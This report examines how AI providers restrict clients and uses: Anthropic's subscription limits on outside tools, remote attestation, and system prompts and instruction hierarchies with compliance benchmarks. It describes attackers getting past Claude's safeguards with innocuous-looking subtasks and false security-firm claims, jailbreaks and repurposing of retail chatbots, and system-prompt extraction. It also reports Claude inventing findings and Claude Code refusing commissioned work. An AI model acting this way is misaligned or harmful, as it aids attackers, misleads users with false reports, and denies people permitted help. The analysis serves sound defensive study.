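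Subscribers argued over whether the strain was real. Their plans already had five-hour and weekly limits, so some said it should not matter which program used up the allowance. Others replied that Anthropic had set those limits expecting few people to reach them. One guessed that an OpenClaw user consumed six to eight times as much as a person typing. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put a full day's work by one OpenClaw agent at $1,000 to $5,000 in API charges, but a subscription's limits would presumably have stopped such an agent much earlier. The second group still seems to have the better argument, because a plan whose limits people seldom reach can cost the provider far more once software reaches them every week.

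The new billing depended on recognising outside tools, and Anthropic got this wrong again that spring. A bug in how its system detected outside tools and handled a project's version history caused extra charges for some customers who were using Claude Code itself. Commenters said the trigger was a file name associated with Hermes, an agent similar to OpenClaw. Shihipar, writing on Hacker News as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund and credit equal to a month's subscription. Several people objected that the server should have openly rejected a suspect request instead of quietly charging for it, though one of them conceded that a warning might also help people evade detection.

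On 6 May, Anthropic announced a deal to use all the computing power of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis and doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for the Pro and Max plans, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). A week later, it said it would let subscribers use outside tools on paid plans again from 15 June, with a separate monthly credit. The credit would be $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan, and would be spent at full API prices (Zed, 2026).

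For heavy users this was a large price increase. It also applied to Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on top of Claude Code, and to a command that lets scripts run Claude Code unattended. But someone who opened the ordinary Claude Code program inside Zed's editor could keep using the main allowance. The plan therefore separated interactive from automated use at least as much as it separated official from outside software.

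Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due. "Nothing changes for now," it told The Decoder, in *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms*. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that the SDK, the scripting command and third-party apps still draw on subscription limits. But in July Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, described signing in to Claude through Pi, an outside coding tool, and seeing a warning that Anthropic would bill this use per token. Both accounts may be accurate if apps built on Anthropic's SDK draw on the plan while tools with their own scaffold cost extra.

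Anthropic's current terms give it discretion over outside tools. Its *Log in to your Claude account* calls an API key the preferred way to use them. Anthropic may allow certain tools on paid subscriptions, but it can charge for them separately, and it prohibits any tool that misrepresents its identity to the server. The terms bar other developers from offering a Claude login in their own products or handling subscribers' credentials. Developers can host an unmodified copy of Claude Code if each user signs in through Anthropic and pays Anthropic directly, which also rules out reselling subscriptions. Anthropic can enforce these rules without notice. Since October, some plans have also included monthly credits for the ordinary API, which subscribers can spend through a key.

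### What the restriction protected

In its January and April explanations, Anthropic cited support, rate limits and capacity. Throughout the dispute, customers with an API key could call the same models from OpenCode, OpenClaw or their own programs. Someone who wanted a model for a harmful purpose and could pay API prices had no need to impersonate Claude Code. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether a provider can enforce a choice of client than about whether doing so prevents misuse.

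Enforcement had mixed results. The January block stopped casual users, at least until they updated their tools, and made developers keep adapting, but it did not prevent impersonation altogether. The price gap that motivated the rule also gave people a reason to break it. On the lower estimate, a heavy user could save about $800 a month by using a disguised tool. Charging separately for outside tools is less disruptive than banning them, but users still save the same amount if their tool escapes detection, and that incentive would remain unless both routes had similar prices.

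Anthropic's rules on harmful use mostly don't depend on the client. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, covers Claude Code, the chat applications, the API and customers of cloud platforms, and the company says it monitors for violations. An official client can still be more restrictive than the model is elsewhere. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports developers' complaints that Claude Code was refusing to help recreate existing games, even on commissioned work. Developers could avoid this restriction by calling the model from another client if it comes from Claude Code's own instructions, but not if it comes from the model or a classifier on the server.

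### An espionage campaign inside the official client

An official scaffold may not make serious misuse harder, even though the provider knows the program and can watch how people use it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case from September 2025 in which a group used the company's Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, while MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, more cautiously describes the group as having a likely connection to China.

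The attackers connected Claude Code to common security-testing tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to other software. They built their own system around it to divide up the work, track progress and combine results from many sessions. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. People chose the targets and authorised the most consequential steps.

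Claude's training did not stop the operation. The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and gave the model tasks that looked harmless individually. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its output, which slowed them somewhat.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September because of its sustained activity, which peaked at thousands of requests, several per second. The company investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. The bans ended the group's access through those accounts, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect automated attacks earlier.

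If Anthropic had permitted its models to run only in Claude Code, the attackers would not have broken the rule, because they were using Claude Code. Claude Code is useful to programmers because it can run commands and connect to other software, and the attackers relied on the same features. They also used it as one part of a larger scaffold that Anthropic did not control. A provider could rule out more uses by offering a client with a fixed set of tools, though many programmers would find it much less useful.

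An official client may help an investigator reconstruct what happened, and knowing how people normally use it may make strange behaviour easier to notice. But Anthropic credits the detection in this case to a long run of suspicious activity, which would have appeared in API traffic too, so the case offers little evidence that the choice of client led to the detection.

### The competition objection

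A rule about clients also affects rival software makers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and also supplies models to companies whose coding tools compete with it. A customer who gets five times as much for the same money in Claude Code has a strong reason to choose it even if another tool is better. One commenter on Shihipar's post argued that the restriction harmed the public by discouraging others from writing a coding agent that might be more efficient or safer. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then shutting out open-source software. He had joined OpenAI in February, seven weeks before Anthropic enforced the restriction in April.

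Defenders of the rule reply that a company may discount its own product without extending the discount to other companies' products. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told users that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The argument is reasonable as long as the API remains open on terms that rival tools can afford. OpenAI also had commercial motives for its more welcoming policy. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that in May, while Anthropic's users were complaining, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use.

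Anthropic has also cut off competitors' access to its models, which is more serious for them than losing a discount. In June 2025 it withdrew nearly all the capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf asked customers to supply their own API keys for Claude and promoted Google's Gemini as an alternative. Windsurf restored direct access for paying users some weeks later.

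In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access. OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models and testing how Claude responded to safety prompts, and Anthropic said this broke its ban on using the service to build competing products. Anthropic gave a similar reason in January 2026, when staff at Elon Musk's company xAI could no longer use Claude in Cursor, another firm's code editor. An xAI co-founder told colleagues that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying the policy to all its major competitors. VentureBeat's sources said the xAI cutoff was separate from the block on outside tools that same week.

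These decisions were about who the customer was, so changing scaffolds would not have helped. They weaken the defence that rivals can always fall back on the API, since Anthropic can also cut off API access for a customer it regards as a competitor. Anthropic can also change its mind about doing business with a competitor. In May 2026, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power.

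## Remote attestation: checking which software and hardware is calling

Any program can identify itself to Anthropic's server as Claude Code, which is why the company had trouble keeping other tools off its subscriptions. Remote attestation gives a server better evidence. Protected hardware in the caller's device reports which software is running there and signs the report with a key that the device's owner is not supposed to be able to extract. Many banking apps and games already screen phones this way. An AI provider could use attestation to accept requests only from its official client. A provider that installs a model on a customer's machines could also use it to check those machines before unlocking the model.

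### What the device signs and what the server must assume

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general design for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A simple version has four steps:

1. The server sends the device a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. A protected part of the device computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
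3. The protected part signs the hash and the nonce together with its private key.
4. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and looks for the hash on a list of approved software.

The device returns the hash *h*, the nonce *n* and the signature Sign_k(h, n), made with the device's key *k*. The server can check these itself or leave that to a separate verifier, such as Google or Apple.

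The measurement in step 2 can be trusted only if the code that takes it can be trusted. When a computer starts, code in read-only memory can measure the program that loads the operating system. That program then measures the core of the operating system, which could in turn measure an application. An attacker who controls one of these layers can make it report any measurement for the layers above. The hash also describes the code only as it was when it was measured, so if someone later alters the program in memory, it still has its approved hash.

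The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old signature, but it doesn't prove that the measurement is recent. If a laptop measured its software on Monday and signed the result on Thursday, the server may receive a two-second-old signature on a three-day-old measurement. Birkholz and colleagues suggest adding the two ages and rejecting the report if the total is above a threshold. The server can time its own exchange with the device, but it has to trust the device about when it took the measurement.

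Step 3 assumes that nobody else has the key. Someone who extracts it, or copies it at the factory, can sign any hash. The server must also check that the signed report describes the machine making the request, since an unapproved machine might otherwise present a report from an approved one. The list in step 4 needs constant upkeep because every update produces a new hash, and an old version with a known flaw will pass until someone removes it.

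Birkholz and colleagues also warn that someone with physical access to a device can attack it in ways that others can't. An organisation may therefore trust machines on its own premises but not identical ones that belong to someone else. An AI provider that checks its customers' computers is relying on machines it doesn't own.

### Two disputes over unofficial messaging clients

In 1999, AOL ended up testing for its own program in a way similar to remote attestation, though without attestation hardware. Microsoft released MSN Messenger on 22 July and let its users exchange messages with people on AOL's much larger network. Associated Press' *AOL jams messenger service as Microsoft cyberwar heats up* reported that AOL blocked these messages the same night. Microsoft released a revised program late the next day, and AOL blocked that within hours. AOL objected that Microsoft was asking people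 for their AOL passwords, and called the unauthorised access "akin to hacking". Microsoft replied that instant messages should pass freely between companies, as email did, according to CBS News' *AOL, Microsoft Square Off*.

David Auerbach, who worked on MSN Messenger, recalled days when AOL broke the connection by morning and Microsoft restored it by evening. Engadget's *Here's how Microsoft tried to win the early instant messaging wars* (2014) reports that this ended in August, when AOL introduced a test that Microsoft could not get around. AOL's program contained a security flaw that Microsoft's lacked, and AOL's server used the flaw to get a response that only the genuine program would give. *Chat Wars* (2015), which quotes Auerbach's account, says Microsoft's next idea was to tell the press about the flaw so that AOL would have to fix it and lose its test. Someone using a false name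 sent the tip to a security researcher, who traced it to Microsoft.

Microsoft dropped the AOL connection on 17 November, just under four months after the launch. Internet News' *Microsoft Concedes to AOL in Messaging War* (1999) reported that Microsoft blamed the flaw, which it said put users at risk. The complaint was fair, because AOL could recognise its own program only as long as it left its customers with this dangerous flaw. Microsoft also had an obvious interest in presenting its defeat as concern for customers.

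Public and legal pressure achieved much less. A week after the launch, Microsoft, Yahoo, AT&T and others published an open letter urging AOL to support a common standard (reproduced in Microsoft's *Computer Industry Representatives Call on AOL to Join in Advancing Instant Messaging* (1999)). When AOL merged with Time Warner in 2001, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred it from adding features such as video until its network worked with others, but the condition exempted the existing text service, according to Next TV's *AOL-TIME WARNER DEAL CLOSES*. The FCC lifted the condition in August 2003 by three votes to two. AOL had argued that it was no longer dominant because its market share had fallen from about 65% to 58.5%, according to Associated Press' *FCC to allow AOL to add video features to instant-messaging software* (2003). Adelstein, one of the two dissenting commissioners,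 thought AOL had not produced the clear and convincing evidence that the FCC required.

Apple defeated an unofficial client much faster in 2023. Beeper Mini, released on 5 December, let people with Android phones use iMessage, Apple's encrypted messaging service, for $1.99 a month. It stopped working three days later. Apple said in a statement that it had blocked "techniques that exploit fake credentials" and cited the risk of spam and exposed metadata (Gurman, 2023, *Apple says it shut down the Beeper Mini app*). Beeper's founder, Eric Migicovsky, replied in the company's *Moving Forward* that the registration data came from real Macs and iPhones. Both descriptions are partly true, because the data was genuine but belonged to a different machine from the phone sending the messages.

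MacRumors' *Beeper Mini Says Jailbreak iPhone Solution is Final Effort* (2023) explains that Apple could pick out Beeper's customers because thousands of them shared the same registration data. Beeper restored service several times, but Apple kept interrupting it. By 18 December, 60% of users could not reach iMessage, according to Android Authority's *Beeper vs Apple battle intensifies* (2023). Three days later, 16 days into the fight, Beeper released a last version, which worked reliably only for people with access to a Mac or an old iPhone. It announced that it had no plans to respond if Apple blocked that version too.

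Two senators and two representatives took Beeper's side and asked the Justice Department to investigate Apple (Bloomberg Law, *Lawmakers Ask DOJ to Probe Apple for Shuttering iMessage Apps*, 2023), but they wrote only days before Beeper gave up. The department and 16 states sued Apple for antitrust violations in March 2024. *Apple hit with massive antitrust case from DOJ, 16 states* (Nylen, 2024) describes the suit as the result of a five-year investigation, so Beeper can have had little effect on its timing. Apple later adopted RCS, a newer texting standard that works across phones, but it had announced that plan before Beeper Mini came out.

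AOL and Apple, which ran the servers, won both disputes through engineering. This was easier partly because Microsoft and Beeper offered their programs to the public. AOL and Apple could download and study each new version, and the large number of users produced an obvious pattern on the server. A few people who share a modified client privately would be harder to find.

### Attestation on phones

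Google and Apple run attestation services that any app developer can use. Google's Play Integrity checks that a request comes from the developer's genuine app, that Google Play installed the app, and that the phone is a certified Android device (Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*). The developer's server receives the result, and the developer, not Google, decides whether to serve the user, ask for more proof of identity, or refuse.

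Play Integrity can return three grades for a device. "Basic" means the check ran on a physical Android device, though its owner may have replaced the operating system. "Device" means the phone is certified and running its manufacturer's approved software. "Strong" also requires a security update within the past year. Since May 2025, all three grades have relied on hardware signals on phones with Android 13 or later. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimated that this change would reduce "device" results by about 0.4% and "strong" results by about 14.5%. Many of the phones that lost the "strong" grade presumably belong to honest people whose manufacturer has stopped sending updates, and an AI provider that required that grade would turn them away.

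With Apple's App Attest, an app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of Apple's chips, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the developer's server can then require a signature at important moments, such as when someone tries to download paid content. Apple extended the service to Macs with macOS 27 in 2026.

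Neither Apple nor Google presents its service as conclusive. Apple's *DeviceCheck* says that App Attest cannot definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system, and that developers should treat the result as one part of a risk assessment. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* says the related anti-tampering features make attacks "harder and costlier". Google's estimates count phones that fail a stricter test. They don't measure how many attackers pass, which is the failure rate a provider would most like to know.

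Developers' own mistakes are easier to measure. *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* (2023) summarises an earlier search of 163,773 Android apps for use of SafetyNet, Play Integrity's predecessor. The researchers confirmed that 62 apps called the service, and none of them implemented the security checks correctly. The small number suggests that the search missed some apps that used the service, but the result is still bad. Play Integrity may be easier to use correctly, and a large AI company would probably take more care than an average app developer.

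In 2023 Google engineers proposed bringing attestation to the web. Under Web Environment Integrity, a website could have asked a visitor's browser for a signed token certifying the browser and the device it ran on. Google argued that this would help websites detect bots and fraud. Critics feared that websites would refuse visitors who used an unusual browser, a modified operating system or an ad blocker. The engineers had anticipated part of this objection, and suggested that browsers could withhold the token from a small share of visits to deter sites from requiring it, since a site that did would lose those visits.

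Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023, saying it had considered the feedback, and limited itself to an experiment with web content embedded in Android apps. Thomas Claburn of The Register, quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), wrote that the scheme had looked to critics like DRM for websites. He added that Apple had already shipped an attestation scheme for the web, Private Access Tokens, which he considered less worrying because Apple's browser has a far smaller market share than Google's Chrome. A website that admitted only Apple devices would lose most of its visitors, but one that admitted only Chrome might have kept enough to remain viable. Public pressure ended Google's proposal, perhaps because Google had asked for comments before finishing the product and no one yet depended on it.

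### The record of secure hardware

On laptops and servers, attestation usually comes with confidential computing, a group of chip features that run software in protected memory that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protect a small part of a program, called an enclave. Newer products from Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia offers similar protection for the processors that run AI models. Researchers have broken most of these products at least once.

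| Attack | What failed | Access the attacker needed | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Secrecy of SGX enclaves, including the attestation key | Running software on the machine | Intel issued updates and replaced keys |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Correctness of calculations inside SGX | Administrator control of the machine | Intel issued updates |
| SGAxe (2020) | Secrecy of the SGX attestation key, on machines with earlier fixes | Running software on the machine | Intel issued updates and replaced keys |
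| Battering RAM (2025) | Protected memory in SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and a device costing about $50 | Intel and AMD treated physical attacks as out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Secrecy of the SGX attestation key | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel treated it as out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Secrecy of attestation keys on newer Intel and AMD servers, which also undermined Nvidia's attestation | Physical access, administrator control and equipment costing under $1,000 | The vendors treated physical attacks as out of scope |

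A leaked attestation key is worse for a remote server than leaked data from one enclave, because an attacker with the key can run any software on any machine and still produce a valid signature for an approved program. After Foreshadow and SGAxe, Intel could limit the damage because servers could use its verification service to check whether a machine had installed the fix. That helps only if servers refuse machines that haven't. In 2022, researchers were able to extract the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep transactions private, because the network still admitted vulnerable computers.

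Software updates can protect against some physical attacks. In December 2024, AMD issued new firmware for one called BadRAM, which needed about $10 of equipment. The attacks of 2025 are harder to fix because they exploit the way these chips encrypt memory. Intel and AMD simplified that encryption so that it could cover large servers at full speed, and an update can't easily change it. For these later attacks, the vendors say customers should control who can touch the machine.

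That position is reasonable for a cloud company with guards and locked racks, which has little reason to attack its own servers. It does not help a provider verify a program on a subscriber's own laptop. Availability is another obstacle. Intel dropped SGX from its new consumer processors starting in 2021. The film industry had required SGX for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs, so recent PCs could not play them through the approved software.

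Even so, attestation makes impersonation considerably harder. Each chip has its own key, so an attacker who extracts one cannot release a universal tool as the programmers of DeCSS did, and the verifier can revoke that key if it detects suspicious use. Extracting a key from a current server chip requires equipment, skill and physical access to a machine, so most people who want a cheaper subscription would give up.

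### An approved program under someone else's control

If attestation works, the server can confirm that a genuine, unmodified copy of the official client sent the request. The hash covers the client's code but not the user's prompt, and the prompt determines what the model does, so a student and a criminal using the same app on the same model of phone produce identical hashes.

The hash also doesn't show who or what is operating the program. Accessibility software and ordinary automation tools can enter text into an application and read the results without changing its code. Google warns that it cannot guarantee that a phone with only a "basic" result isn't acting as a proxy for another system. Apple counts roughly how many attested keys a device has created in the past 30 days, and *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) recommends using this count to spot a compromised device that is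 acting as a broker for others. The count would expose a busy broker sooner than someone who runs one phone for private use.

Coding tools are especially easy to operate from outside because their makers designed them for it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, attestation would only have confirmed that the attackers were using Claude Code.

### What AI providers do with attestation

No major AI provider is publicly known to require hardware attestation from the programs that call its API. Attestation would make little sense for most API traffic, because customers write their own programs and providers have no approved list to compare them with. OpenAI's controls for GPT-6 Cyber rely instead on approved accounts and registered network addresses. These at least tie a request to an organisation that OpenAI has reviewed, which a hash of the calling program would not do.

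Official clients are better candidates for attestation. People with modified Android phones have reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT app would not let them sign in and showed a message about a failed Play Integrity check, so some phone apps seem to use attestation. Coding tools are harder to attest because they run on Windows and Linux as well as Macs, often on rented servers, and programmers expect to be able to change their own machines. OpenAI also publishes the source code of Codex, so a user can compile a copy whose hash is not on any list of approved builds.

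AI companies have used attestation more prominently in the other direction, to reassure customers about what software the server is running. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, an iPhone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. The incentives are better here because Apple owns the servers and would damage its own reputation by tampering with them.

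Attestation can also protect a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. Birkholz and colleagues list this among the standard uses of attestation. A manufacturer ships an encrypted model and releases the key only after the customer's device passes the check. Since 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models for servers in customers' own buildings, with Nvidia's confidential computing to protect both the model and the customer's data. A provider that lets customers run its model on their own servers loses much of its ability to watch for misuse, and the hardware has to prevent copying by people who can open the case.

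For a bank or a government department, a contract and the threat of a lawsuit probably protect the provider as much as the chip does. But a provider should be more reluctant to rely on attestation to protect weights than to verify clients. It can respond to a forged client attestation by revoking the key and closing the account, whereas it can't recover weights once a customer has extracted them.

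## Instructions and context kept on the provider's servers

Attestation can confirm that a request came from a genuine app, but it can't limit what the user types into that app. A company can instead surround the user's text with material the user can't edit. When someone asks a shop's chatbot a question, the shop's server typically builds a much longer request. The request starts with a system prompt, may include a template with sample questions and answers, a list of tools the model can call, and the stored conversation so far, and ends with the new question. The server then sends it all to the AI provider with the shop's API key. AI providers build requests in much the same way for their own chat apps.

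Because the provider's server adds the instructions to the user's text, users can't delete them. But the model processes both together, and nothing in that step checks its answer against the instructions, so it follows them only as far as it has learned to.

Models have learned this to very different degrees. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a test of eight models with system and user instructions that conflicted over formatting, wording or style. Some models mostly followed the system prompt, others mostly followed the user, and for the rest it made no difference which message an instruction came in. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, usually followed the user. The researchers could tell from its internal activity which instruction it would follow, and by adjusting that activity they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. They tried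 this on only one model and four conflicts, but the result illustrates that obedience depends on a model's internal activity as well as on how the server labels the text.

### A chatbot that answers only maths questions

Shevlane gives an early example of a developer using a template to restrict GPT-3 to questions about mathematics. The template contains three questions, each with an answer attributed to the model. Two are about mathematics and are answered correctly ("The hypotenuse" and "An integer"). The third asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and the answer is "Sorry, I only answer questions about mathematics." The developer's server adds the user's question at the end, and GPT-3 continues the text by writing the next answer.

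Shevlane writes that the hope is for the model to generalise from these examples. It has to infer from one refusal that the rule excludes cookery and football as well as politics. The examples also leave borderline cases open, such as a question about the life of a mathematician. Developers can try different templates until one usually gives the answers they want, but they can't test every question users might ask.

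Shevlane adds that the AI provider sees the prompts sent to its API, so in theory it could notice if a developer made the chatbot more open-ended than promised. The provider would need a record of what the developer promised. OpenAI had one while it reviewed applications before launch, but it stopped requiring that review in 2022. Monitoring the template would also miss users who get off-topic answers while the template stays the same. To catch those, the provider would have to check the answers too, and know what subject each developer intended.

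### Customer-service bots put to other uses

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, found that its ChatGPT-based assistant would do much more than discuss cars. One visitor got it to write a program for fluid-flow equations. Another, Chris Bakke, got it to accept $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe with a list price of $58,195. According to VentureBeat, affected dealerships began disabling their bots after their supplier, Fullpath, noticed the extra activity. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) notes that the dealership did not honour the offer.

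Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, shared logs in which the bot had resisted many other attempts, and said that normal shoppers asked about brake lights, service appointments and the like. Horwitz had a product to defend, but the point is fair. People post funny failures online but rarely the refusals, so viral cases can't show how often a bot fails.

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, had similar trouble in March 2026, when a user posted its answer to a technical question about robotics. A Tom's Hardware reporter then tested Rufus for the article *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*. Rufus explained the differences between two families of computer processor and began to answer a question about an AI bubble, but stopped partway through. The reporter's other attempts failed. A reader objected that it is reasonable to ask a shopping assistant to compare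 processors. Amazon presumably wants Rufus to discuss any product it sells, so Rufus's limits are much harder to define than a maths tutor's.

That same month, people found that Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would write computer code. CX Foundation reported on 24 March that Chipotle had fixed this. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, one developer nevertheless connected Pepper to the coding agent OpenCode, so that programmers could use the bot without visiting Chipotle's website. Chipotle quickly changed its product again and the connection stopped working, but others had already copied the project's code.

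Lawyers told Gizmodo that asking a free public chatbot off-topic questions was unlikely to count as criminal hacking. One compared it to taking too many free samples in a shop. Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, though it would struggle to show much financial damage. The developer had also invited others to do the same with other companies' bots, which one of the lawyers thought was legally riskier.

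A 2023 project called GPT4free had already done this on a larger scale. It passed people's questions to sites such as You.com and Quora, which paid for OpenAI's models and offered them to visitors. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Threatens Popular GitHub Project With Lawsuit Over API Use* reported that it was that week's most popular new project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its developer, a student, said OpenAI had given him five days to take it down or face a lawsuit. He removed the code for individual sites when their owners asked. He said he had also advised them to secure their systems, but that none had.

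GPT4free sent requests to sites that offered general-purpose chatbots, and their servers answered even though the sites had never meant to serve it. This didn't depend on a model disobeying its system prompt, so a better-trained model would not have helped. Requiring visitors to sign in, or limiting how much each could use, probably would have. Chipotle had both problems, since its bot wrote code when asked and its server accepted questions from elsewhere.

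### How often models keep to their instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued that models were easy to manipulate because they often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and strangers. They proposed an explicit order of priority and trained models on artificial conflicts between its levels. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the 2025 benchmark IHEval showed that merely stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little.

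OpenAI currently ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool output. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give away answers. When a student asks for just the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0, a model that ignores the hierarchy replies "x = -1", while one that follows it factors the left side and asks what value of x makes it zero.

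To teach this, OpenAI rewarded a version of its small model GPT-5 Mini for following simple rules, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", despite a lower-ranking message designed to make it break them. A short program could check each answer, so OpenAI did not need another model's judgement. The score on conflicts between developers and users rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and the score on a test of attempts to get a tutor to misbehave rose from 0.97 to 0.99. The training also lowered a measure of how much people liked the model's answers, from 0.46 to 0.40.

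Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, came closest to testing the maths-only chatbot. They wrote system prompts for 21 narrow assistants, each with permitted and forbidden subjects, examples of refusals, and rules for resisting manipulation. They tried these on 20 open-weight models, using 50 suitable questions per assistant and 3,351 exam questions from unrelated subjects. They also had a model reword the exam questions so that they looked relevant to each assistant while still asking for the same information. The English results for four of the larger models were:

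| Model | Suitable questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Mistral's model was by far the best at refusing disguised questions, but it turned away more than a quarter of the people who asked suitable ones. A shop might well prefer Qwen's model, which served nearly all genuine customers and refused nearly all plain off-topic questions, even though it gave determined users free answers. Prompts that directed the models back to their rules helped considerably, and Llama-3.3 improved by 41%.

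Newer and closed models do better, at least when users disguise their requests less thoroughly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system prompts and users, running each conflict five times. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. They did best at staying within a permitted topic (97.1%) and worst at obeying a ban on using any tools (53.2%). GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models with detailed results, averaged 98.3% across all types of rule.

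Developers can improve compliance with the system prompt a lot by writing better instructions, but longer instructions also give the model more to get wrong. On direct requests to break a rule, compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. It fell back to 85.0% when the prompt also demanded a scripted refusal, partly because the model then had to get the refusal right to pass.

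Each of these tests gave the user only one message, while real users can keep trying. If every attempt to get an off-topic answer had an independent 2.9% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can end a suspicious conversation. Even so, a 97% compliance rate offers little protection against a patient user, though it is much more useful against casual repurposing.

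### Why hiding the prompt adds little

Companies often tell a model to keep its system prompt secret. Users extracted the confidential instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot within days of its launch in February 2023, and collections of leaked prompts have circulated since. Models have become better at keeping their prompts secret. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5 scored above 99% on tests that included attempts to extract the prompt. But a single user who succeeds can post the prompt for everyone. The company can change the prompt after a leak, though the new one may leak too.

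Keeping a system prompt secret also protects less than it seems to. Anyone can guess that a car dealer's bot has instructions to talk about cars, and users can learn roughly where its limits are from what it refuses. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude applications since 2024, and xAI began publishing those of its Grok chatbot in 2025. If a leaked prompt would get a company in trouble, it probably contains something that belongs elsewhere, such as a password or a discount code.

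### Limits that the model cannot override

Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, told CX Foundation that companies should "enforce scope at the product level, not just in the prompt". Ordinary software can do some of this. When a model uses a tool, it writes a request, and other software decides whether to carry it out. That software can reject any tool that isn't on an allow-list, a fixed list of permitted tools. The models in McCauley and colleagues' study broke the ban on tools almost half the time because the tools were available and only the instructions prohibited them. A server that ran no tools would have stopped all those calls.

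The software can also check the details of a call, for example by allowing refunds only on the customer's own orders and up to $50. These limits make the system less flexible, since a customer with an unusual but reasonable problem has to wait for a human, and developers must add each new function themselves. An allow-list also has no effect on what the model writes, such as the computer code that the Chevrolet and Chipotle bots produced without needing any tools.

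Fixed input fields are stricter. A parcel company could ask for a tracking number and offer a menu of five problems, and its server could reject anything else, so users would have nowhere to type a request for code. But someone whose problem isn't on the menu would get no help, and the company would lose most of the benefit of a language model, which is letting customers explain things in their own words. Adding a comment box would restore that benefit, but also much of the risk of misuse. Providers can also narrow what an endpoint returns.

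A separate topic check lets users write freely. *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism* (2025) describes a bot for visitors to Hsinchu, Taiwan, that sorts each question before the main model answers. The bot refuses questions that aren't about tourism or the bot itself. The software also scores how closely each question matches passages in the bot's tourist information and requires at least 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. A higher threshold would exclude more off-topic questions, but also more questions from tourists who phrase things oddly or ask about something the documents don't cover.

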